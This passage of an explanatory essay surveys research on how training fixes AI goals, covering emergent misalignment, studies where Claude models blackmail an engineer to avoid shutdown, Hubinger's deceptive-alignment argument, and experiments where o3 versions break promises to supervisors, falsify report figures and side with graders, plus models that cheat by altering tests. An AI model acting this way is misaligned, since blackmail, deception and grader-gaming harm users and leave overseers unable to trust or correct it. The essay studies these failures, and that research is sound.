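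It also isn't enough for the concept to exist. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced the features behind emergent misalignment to pretraining documents and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents didn't reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers the researchers generated from the same material did. A likely reason is that training on stories about villains teaches the model about villains, while training on answers in a villain's voice changes how the model itself responds.

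### Good behaviour that stays narrow

Anthropic's experience with its Claude models is mixed on whether "behave well" is one concept that spreads easily, as "behave badly" may be. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied fictional tests in which a model can achieve its goal by unethical means, for example by blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 used such means in 22% of cases. The researchers fine-tuned it on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant avoided unethical means in very similar situations, but the rate fell only to 15%.

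They then generated new transcripts with a hidden instruction that made the assistant discuss the ethics of its choice, and removed the instruction before training. Training on these transcripts reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, yet misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

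In another dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. Three million tokens of this advice improved the test results as much as the 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and the resulting model also did best overall on the audit. The model didn't learn the narrow solution, which would have been to give ethical advice and still blackmail engineers.

The improvement depended on having Claude rewrite each answer in the advice data to fit Anthropic's constitution for the model, not on the subject of the data. When the researchers left this step out, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

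Kutasov and colleagues think the advice works because it teaches ethical reasoning and not just correct answers, though they don't claim to fully understand the mechanism. In terms of description length, a bare refusal is consistent with many rules, including "don't use compromising emails against staff". It also adds little information when the model would already have refused in 78% of cases. A detailed explanation contains many words that the crude rule doesn't help to predict, whereas a concept of Claude's values helps to predict most of them. Training on explanations can therefore favour the general rule. Kutasov and colleagues didn't measure this, but it is consistent with the failure of the unrewritten advice.

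Documents can also strengthen the concept before the model is trained on any conversations. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories in which AI characters behave admirably. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that stories about villains don't reliably cause misalignment, because these documents were about Claude or other AIs, and the researchers trained the model on ordinary conversations afterwards, so the model had a chance to connect the character with its own role as the assistant.

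Narrow learning also seems to have caused the original problem. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the good behaviour learned there did not carry over to tests in which the model could act. When they added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to the safety training, results on the tests improved faster, even though the tools were useless for the tasks. The narrow goal "behave well in plain conversation" had fitted the old data perfectly, but it did not cover the new examples with tools.

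Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team takes a similar view of alignment training in general, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This claim is based on experience, not a controlled comparison, but it comes from people who examine the company's newest models.

Training aimed at a single failure can have broad effects. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods for each of ten failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark and in longer behavioural audits. The agents had to improve several safety benchmarks at once, which would tend to eliminate methods that improved results on only one kind of test.

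### When training fits the errors in the feedback

Developers usually want the general solution, "do what we meant", but their feedback contains mistakes. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model may learn the intended behaviour anyway if it has the right concept and the mistakes follow no pattern. It cites experiments by Burns and colleagues (2023), in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels became more accurate than the weaker model. Giving the strong model extra text about the task beforehand, without labels, made it better at recovering the right answers. This last result is close to the causal test that Lovering and colleagues had proposed for easy and hard features.

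If raters like agreement, however, their mistakes are predictable, and a model can earn reward by following the rule "agree with the user". Harris and colleagues built a small example in which a model sees a one-digit sum and a user's answer, and has to say whether the answer is right. The model earns 1 point for catching a wrong answer and s points for wrongly accepting it, with s between 0.5 and 1.5. If s averages 1, a model that always agrees earns as much as one that checks the sum, without doing any arithmetic.

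Ordinary training on this reward did not help a model that was already inclined to agree. Its rate of wrongly accepting answers was 47.4% before training and 47.9% afterwards. Harris and colleagues then added a label to each training example that described how easily the evaluator was swayed. With a label for a completely strict evaluator, which the model had never seen in training, the rate fell to an average of 21.6%, though three of the nine runs did not improve. Labels that didn't match the rewards did not help.

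In a second experiment, they trained a model on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant. When asked for unbiased text afterwards, the model scored 64.8% for even-handedness, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels. The original model had scored 82.0%, so the labels prevented a little under half of the drop caused by the slanted data.

The labels let the model separate the evaluator's faults from the task. But in the arithmetic experiment, the model earns the most reward by suiting its answers to whichever evaluator the label describes, which is honest only when the label describes a strict one. The method may therefore produce good behaviour by teaching the model to please its grader, and the experiments don't show whether the model has learned to do that or to be accurate regardless of the grader.

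Whether a rule is narrow or general thus doesn't determine how easily a model learns it. The general rule is easier to learn when the model already has a concept that covers it and nothing in the data contradicts applying that concept everywhere. Training on bad medical advice met both conditions until Kaczér and colleagues added 270 good answers. This changed what the data penalised but not the model's concepts, and the model learned the narrow rule instead. Burns and colleagues strengthened the concept but left the labels faulty, and the model moved towards the intended rule.

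## Whether an early proxy persists through training

A model doesn't always keep the rule it learns first. In mazes without inner walls, agents headed for the corner for a while and then learned to go straight to the cheese. A proxy lasts only if something stops later training from replacing it in the same way.

### When a proxy leaves little error to correct

A good proxy removes most of the errors that would otherwise drive further learning. Suppose a classifier chooses between two answers by adding up the evidence from two features, the proxy and the full rule. Standard training adjusts each feature's weight in proportion to the probability that the classifier gave to the wrong answer. This probability starts at 50%. Once the proxy alone has reduced it to 1%, the classifier learns the full rule fifty times more slowly. Pezeshki and colleagues analysed this effect in 2021 under the name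 *gradient starvation*.

Now suppose that 1% of the examples distinguish the proxy from the full rule. On these, the classifier gives the wrong answer a probability of 99%, which pushes it hard towards the full rule and away from the proxy. The average push on each feature is

proxy: 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

full rule: 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0198

The proxy stops getting stronger while the full rule continues to strengthen, so starvation delays the full rule but doesn't stop the network from learning it. If no examples distinguish the two, training strengthens both by the same small amount and the proxy stays stronger.

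The maze agents that Brown and Young trained showed a similar effect when they already valued one feature of a new target.

### Behaviours that a model rarely tries

Reinforcement learning adds another obstacle, because a model learns only from the outputs it produces. If the model rarely uses a better strategy, training has few chances to reward that strategy.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the training of a language model, uses an equation from population genetics to predict how fast a behaviour spreads. The equation applies to GRPO, a common training method that compares the scores of a group of the model's answers to the same task. Let π be the share of answers that show the behaviour, and let g be how far they outscore the others, measured in standard deviations of the group's scores. Answers with the behaviour then score (1 − π)g above the group's average, and the others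 score πg below it.

Each kind of answer changes the model in proportion to how often it occurs and how far it is from the average. The behaviour gains weight in proportion to π × (1 − π)g, and the alternatives lose weight in proportion to (1 − π) × πg. Adding the two gives the rate at which the behaviour's log-odds L rise:

dL/dt ≈ 2κηg π(1 − π)

Here t is the number of training batches, and κη is a constant for the training method. The rate is highest when half the answers show the behaviour and falls almost to zero when very few do.

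If g stays constant, we can solve the equation for the time a better strategy takes to reach half of all answers. Times in the table are in units of 1/(2κηg) batches. The last column gives the evidence a Bayesian learner would need to move from the same starting odds to even odds.

| Starting share of answers | Training time to reach half | Evidence a Bayesian learner needs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 units | 3.2 bits |
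| 1% | 108 units | 6.6 bits |
| 0.1% | 1,013 units | 10.0 bits |

A strategy that starts at 0.1% instead of 10% needs about three times as much evidence in the Bayesian calculation, but about 76 times as much training under this equation. If simplicity bias makes a proxy common early on, the proxy could last long after the data start to favour something else. This may partly explain why GPT-2 and the maze agents needed so many more distinguishing examples than the crossover formula predicted.

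Training can also reinforce a common behaviour more than an equally good but rarer one. Suppose 60% of answers follow a proxy, 20% follow the intended goal and 20% fail. The proxy and the intended goal earn the same reward, but the proxy gains three times as much weight per batch because it occurs three times as often. In the Bayesian calculation for CoinRun, by contrast, the odds between two rules that fit equally well never changed. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a post on work by the research group Geodesic, calls such effects "rich-get-richer dynamics".

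An early habit isn't necessarily permanent. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), language models played games in which a key usually opened a chest, but sometimes the player did better by switching to something else after the key failed. In all six versions of the training method, the models moved towards the better choice, whether that was to switch or to keep using the key, even though they had used the key in most of the rewarded games. On new problems, training closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the original model and the best possible policy. However, when successful switches were rare across the training problems, training strengthened the existing habit.

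The *Beam Model Technical Report* also found that a model's behaviour before reinforcement learning only partly predicted its behaviour afterwards. Alignment-related behaviours were already present before this training, but their frequency could change greatly during it. Predictions were more accurate when they combined a behaviour's starting frequency with its advantage under the reward.

### A goal that training no longer corrects

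In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger gives a different reason for a proxy to persist, which applies only to a model that can understand its own training. He again assumes that training is varied enough for every crude proxy to fail sometimes.

Early in training, the model has some proxies and some knowledge of the world. Improving either brings diminishing returns. A CoinRun agent that confuses "go right" with "get the coin" loses little at first, so learning to jump over obstacles improves its performance more than refining its goal would. Once it can jump well, refining the goal helps more. Hubinger therefore expects gradient descent to improve proxies and world knowledge together. If either gets ahead, he expects it to be world knowledge, because in hard tasks it's usually easy to find something that correlates with success and hard to learn enough to succeed. He notes that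 developers use far more computation on pretraining, which mostly teaches a model about the world, than on fine-tuning, which mostly improves its proxies.

A model can keep pursuing an early proxy even when it knows more about the objective than the proxy captures. Suppose an agent finds coins with a crude detector that sometimes responds to other yellow objects, while its world model contains an accurate concept of a coin. The agent will sometimes chase the wrong objects even though it knows enough to avoid them. It would score higher if it used that knowledge to choose its actions.

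Training could make the connection by replacing the detector with a pointer to the accurate concept. Hubinger thinks this can happen gradually, as a new circuit that uses the world model starts to influence the agent's actions, scores better than the old detector and replaces it. But the pointer must refer to the right thing, and the agent loses reward each time it doesn't.

Alternatively, training could keep the crude proxy but extend its time horizon, so that the agent wants yellow objects forever instead of just in the current episode. An agent that understands its training then has a reason to do whatever scores well, because this lets it keep its goal and pursue it later. It immediately uses everything it knows about the training objective, without needing a correct pointer to it. Hubinger considers extending the time horizon the shorter and easier change.

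From then on, the goal has no effect on the score. The agent behaves the same way during training whether it wants yellow objects, stamps or paperclips, so errors no longer change the goal. The early proxy has become permanent, although the agent's behaviour in training is as good as its knowledge allows. Hubinger allows one exception, *regularisation*, the part of training that favours some parameter settings over others regardless of the score.

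If the proxies came to match the full objective before the model understood its training, deception would bring no benefit. Hubinger thinks this order of events is very unlikely when the objective is complex.

### If the concept comes before the goal

In Hubinger's story, a model already has proxies when it learns what its trainers want. Pretraining may reverse this order. A language model learns about instructions, promises and ethical rules from text, while long-term goals have no obvious use in predicting the next word. Developers can also tell the model in plain language what they want when fine-tuning begins. Training could then point the model's emerging goals at a concept it already has, without first building a crude proxy. Any examples that distinguish the concept from a proxy would favour the concept.

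On this view, a flawed understanding of the objective isn't dangerous in the way Hubinger describes. Suppose a model's goal is to follow its developers' ethical rules as it understands them, and it has misunderstood one. The model has no separate goal to protect, so it can't pretend to follow the rules while pursuing something else. When the misunderstanding causes a bad answer, training corrects the model's understanding of the rule, and its goal improves too.

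The natural reply is the example of the duckling, whose goal didn't improve when it learned which bird was its mother. So it matters what the pointer refers to. A model can use a better understanding of what the developers mean if it has learned "do what the developers mean", but not if it has learned "do what the text in this box says". Pretraining supplies both concepts, but fine-tuning still has to distinguish them. The RoBERTa experiments suggest that having a concept early isn't enough, since those models could learn grammatical features long before they preferred them to superficial ones.

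The two accounts also disagree about how easily a short-term goal could become a long-term one. Gradient descent makes small changes, and a slightly longer-term goal may not be long-term enough to make deception worthwhile. Suppose an agent can get 10 coins now by breaking the rules, or 6 coins now and 1,000 after training by following them. If it gives later coins a weight of w, it prefers to follow the rules when

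6 + 1,000w > 10

or when w is more than 0.004. Below that, caring a little more about the future doesn't change which option it prefers, so training may have nothing to reinforce. In a more realistic case, caring about the future could even lower the score, because the agent might give up reward in the current episode for some later benefit. But the threshold is very low if the later prize is large. Models also choose actions with some probability and don't switch all at once, so training might detect a benefit before the agent crosses the threshold. The objection makes Hubinger's "short and simple" change less certain without ruling it out.

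Deception also requires the model to know that it is in training, and this knowledge doesn't help it deceive until it has a long-term goal. If both were useful only for deception, training would not favour either one without the other. Hubinger argues that the knowledge is useful anyway. Language models learn how training works because they have to predict papers on machine learning, and an agent needs to understand its own situation to plan well. The long-term goal is therefore the more doubtful requirement.

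Even if pretrained models rarely acquire long-term goals of their own, they could still pursue the wrong target. For example, a model could pursue a high score on its current task without planning beyond it.

### Different results from the same data

The experiments on path dependence don't settle how long early rules last. Copies of BERT that agreed in training generalised differently, which is good evidence that the rule each one learned depended on something about the individual run and not only on the training data. But the copies could have diverged late in training, so the result doesn't show that each kept a rule it had learned early. Hubinger also mentions reinforcement learning runs with identical settings in which some agents do well and others learn almost nothing, but failing to find a good strategy is a different problem from performing well with the wrong goal.

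Agreement between runs doesn't rule out persistence either. If the coin is always at the right-hand end, every run could start with "go right" and finish with it. Hubinger acknowledges that similar runs can reach the same result while their early behaviour also predicts that result. He thinks there is a continuum between high and low path dependence, but in the talk he mostly treats them as two separate cases.

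Grokking is more direct evidence that training can replace an early solution. The network can answer its training examples correctly long before it learns the general method, so the remaining errors on those examples do little to change the solution. The usual explanation is partly that regularisation continues to favour solutions with smaller parameters after the errors have almost disappeared. Hubinger allows the same exception for the goal of a deceptive model. Grokking shows that a perfect score doesn't necessarily protect a solution from change, though an arithmetic network has no goal and no understanding of its training.

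Mingard and colleagues compared how often gradient descent found each function with how often that function would arise if they drew a network's parameters at random and kept only the networks that performed well. Hubinger describes the two probabilities as similar but not identical. Random sampling has no early stage of learning, so the similarity suggests that early learning had little influence on what gradient descent found in these experiments.

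However, those networks learned from a fixed set of examples. In reinforcement learning, a model's early habits affect what it tries and therefore what it later learns from. This makes path dependence more likely and makes experiments on reinforcement learning more relevant to large models than experiments on classifiers.

### Testing o3 at several stages of one training run

OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research ran such a test on a large language model, OpenAI's reasoning model o3. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies four versions of o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run. The run aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training, so none of these versions is the o3 that OpenAI released.

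The researchers wanted to know how far each version's behaviour depended on what it believed its grader rewarded, a dependence they call *reward-seeking*. Observing ordinary training can't reveal this, because a model that aims to help the user and one that aims to please the grader act alike when the grader rewards helpful answers. The researchers therefore needed the model to believe that the grader rewarded something different from what the user wanted.

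The researchers fine-tuned each version on made-up documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, that treated the claim as true. They chose this over stating the claim in the prompt because a capable model might not believe the prompt, or might recognise a test and choose whatever it thought the testers wanted to see. The documents described what the grader and other parties preferred but never showed an AI acting on that information, so the model couldn't copy the behaviour. Each set contained about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens, and each model trained on two opposing sets.

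The preferences concerned three harmless choices of programming style, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. The researchers set the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against a fictional European law that served as a control. They also set these three against one another. For each pair, they trained one copy of the model to believe that the grader wanted style f and the other party wanted the opposite, and a second copy to believe the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking was

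gap = logit R(grader wants f) − logit R(grader wants the opposite)

where R is the share of programs written in style f and logit R is the logarithm of the odds, ln(R/(1 − R)). A positive gap means that the model sided with the grader. With three styles, six pairs and two directions, this took 36 fine-tuned models for each version of o3.

The contrast was necessary because in early trials the researchers described only one party's wishes, and the models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. For instance, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a style required by European law because it assumed the leadership would support the law.

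As a check, they trained three copies of another model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified the favoured party every time. On the other three tests, it rated the user-pleasing copy as slightly favouring the grader. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and training had moved the copy towards users, so the method was better at detecting this change than at identifying which party the copy favoured.

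During the o3 run, the average gap in favour of the grader rose in every pairing that included it. In pairings without the grader, the gap stayed flat or changed comparatively little. If later versions had only become better at absorbing documents, we would expect their behaviour to change more in those pairings too. The average covered 14 programming tests. The rise was clear and nearly steady on two of the four main tests, but smaller and less certain on the other two.

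The researchers then replaced programming style with honesty. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but could finish its work only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
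|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high under one belief as under the other for the early version, and about 68 times as high for the late version. A second test, in which the model could falsify figures in a regulatory report, also showed a small difference early in the run and a large one later.

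The late version was already breaking promises at about the same rate before it read the documents, so the 87% doesn't show that the documents taught it to. They changed its behaviour only when they said the grader rewarded honesty. The early version became more honest after either set of documents, perhaps because both sets discussed honesty at length. Still, its behaviour depended much less than the late version's on whether the grader or the leadership wanted honesty.

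In one transcript, the late version recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader would run tests on the finished code, and decided to make the promise and break it. But such remarks are an unreliable measure, because on tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the two versions reasoned openly about graders in a similar share of transcripts (30% to 32%) but responded very differently to changed beliefs.

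This is strong evidence against the idea that a model's target is fixed early in training. It also weakens Hubinger's guess that a model would be unlikely to care about anything as remote as its reward and would refer instead to the people around it. The late version often gave more weight to the grader than to users or the company's leaders. However, the tests don't show whether it wanted the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. A deceptive model might also follow the grader, so the experiment can't distinguish a changed goal from an old goal that the model now pursues by seeking reward.

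The evidence about o3 comes from a single run and mostly short tasks, and the fine-tuning may have changed more than the models' beliefs. Results from two other models provide some support. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that cheated on programming tasks by altering the tests. Højmark and colleagues found that on short tasks, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The cheating version of Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so the training seems to have taught them something broader than how to alter a test file.

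### Why varied training can favour seeking reward

The usual remedy for a proxy is more varied training, such as moving the coin. This worked in CoinRun because the reward was always for touching the coin, so moving it made only "go right" fail. Varied training may have the opposite effect when the rival goal is reward itself. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several models and training methods. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

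We can see why by treating training as a form of selection. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) does this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes the average level of a trait. Suppose that z measures how strongly an output shows some trait, and that one step of training multiplies the output's probability in proportion to w. If the outputs themselves don't change, the equation is

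change in average z = Cov(w, z) / average w

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when outputs with more of the trait also tend to gain probability. For example, suppose 20% of outputs have a trait, and training multiplies their weight by 1.2 and leaves the others unchanged. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.032 and the average w is 1.04, so the trait's share rises by about 3.1 percentage points.

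A trait can spread during training even if the reward doesn't depend on it. In one experiment, researchers trained a simple policy with a reward that depended only on the quality of its actions, and varied how closely an irrelevant trait was correlated with quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative. A proxy can therefore spread as long as it is positively correlated with reward, and it starts to disappear when enough examples that distinguish it from the full objective make the covariance negative.

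If what a model learns in one environment carries over to the others, a strategy that works in all of a hundred environments is reinforced by success in each, while a trick that works in only one is reinforced only there. Redwood Research describes a motivation as a pattern in the network that makes actions more likely when the network predicts they will lead to a particular result. When that result is reward, the same pattern can lead the model to pass the tests in one task and flatter the reader in another, so success in both tasks strengthens it.

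The equation from the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Suppose each environment has its own trick, which the model initially uses in 10% of its answers there, while it seeks reward in only 0.1%. From the earlier table, a trick needs 13 units of training to reach half the answers in its environment, and reward-seeking needs 1,013. Suppose developers divide 1,300 units equally among the environments. With 10 environments, each trick gets 130 units and takes over almost completely, which leaves reward-seeking little advantage. With 200, each trick gets only 6.5 units and rises to about 19%, while reward-seeking gets the full 1,300 and passes 50%. The exact numbers mean little, because the calculation treats each strategy as if it competed only with the model's original behaviour and assumes that reward-seeking carries over perfectly between environments.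 But it shows how varied training can let a strategy that starts out a hundred times rarer overtake the tricks.

*Physics of RL*, an essay based on a different toy model, reaches a similar conclusion. Enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant by the end of training, however unlikely it was at the start. The variety needed roughly follows a power law in the initial probability of reward-seeking, because plotting one against the other on logarithmic scales gives a nearly straight line.

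Training on varied environments removes narrow proxies because simplicity bias favours a short general rule. A separate trick for each of 200 environments has a long total description, while "do what the grader rewards" is a single rule for a model that already understands graders. "Do what the user wants" is also general, so it gains from the same variety. If graders never made mistakes, the intended goal could succeed everywhere that reward-seeking did. But when a grader rewards code that passes its tests without doing the job, reward-seeking has an advantage over the intended goal. It can have this advantage wherever graders make such mistakes, while a trick specific to one environment could help only there.

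A reader of *Physics of RL* suggested that developers could reward answers for staying on task as well as for their results, but called this a "band-aid fix". The new reward would also need a grader, and it would help to the extent that the grader could distinguish honest work from work that only looks honest.

### When the new target applies only to graded tasks

A late change doesn't necessarily replace everything a model learned earlier. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, this "Hacker Opus" readily cheated on benchmarks but was no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tests that didn't involve hacking or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot and resisted an attempt to persuade it to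 escape to the open internet.

The researchers could get the model to do what it had refused to do by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible. Training had spread the new behaviour from some graded tasks to others, while the earlier behaviour survived where there was no sign of a grader. This differs from emergent misalignment, in which training on bad advice about one subject led to bad behaviour on many others. A likely reason is that every environment in the cheating run had a grader, so nothing in the data favoured cheating without one.

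By the description-length argument, "cheat if there is a grader" should be a longer rule than "always cheat", just as a rule to give bad advice only about medicine is longer than a rule to give bad advice. But a model that pursues reward doesn't need the extra condition, because without a grader it has no reward to pursue and could fall back on habits from earlier training. The result also fits a model that learned a separate way of behaving for graded tasks. To distinguish these two explanations, researchers could change Hacker Opus's beliefs about what its grader rewards, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3, and see whether it stops cheating when it believes the grader rewards honest work.
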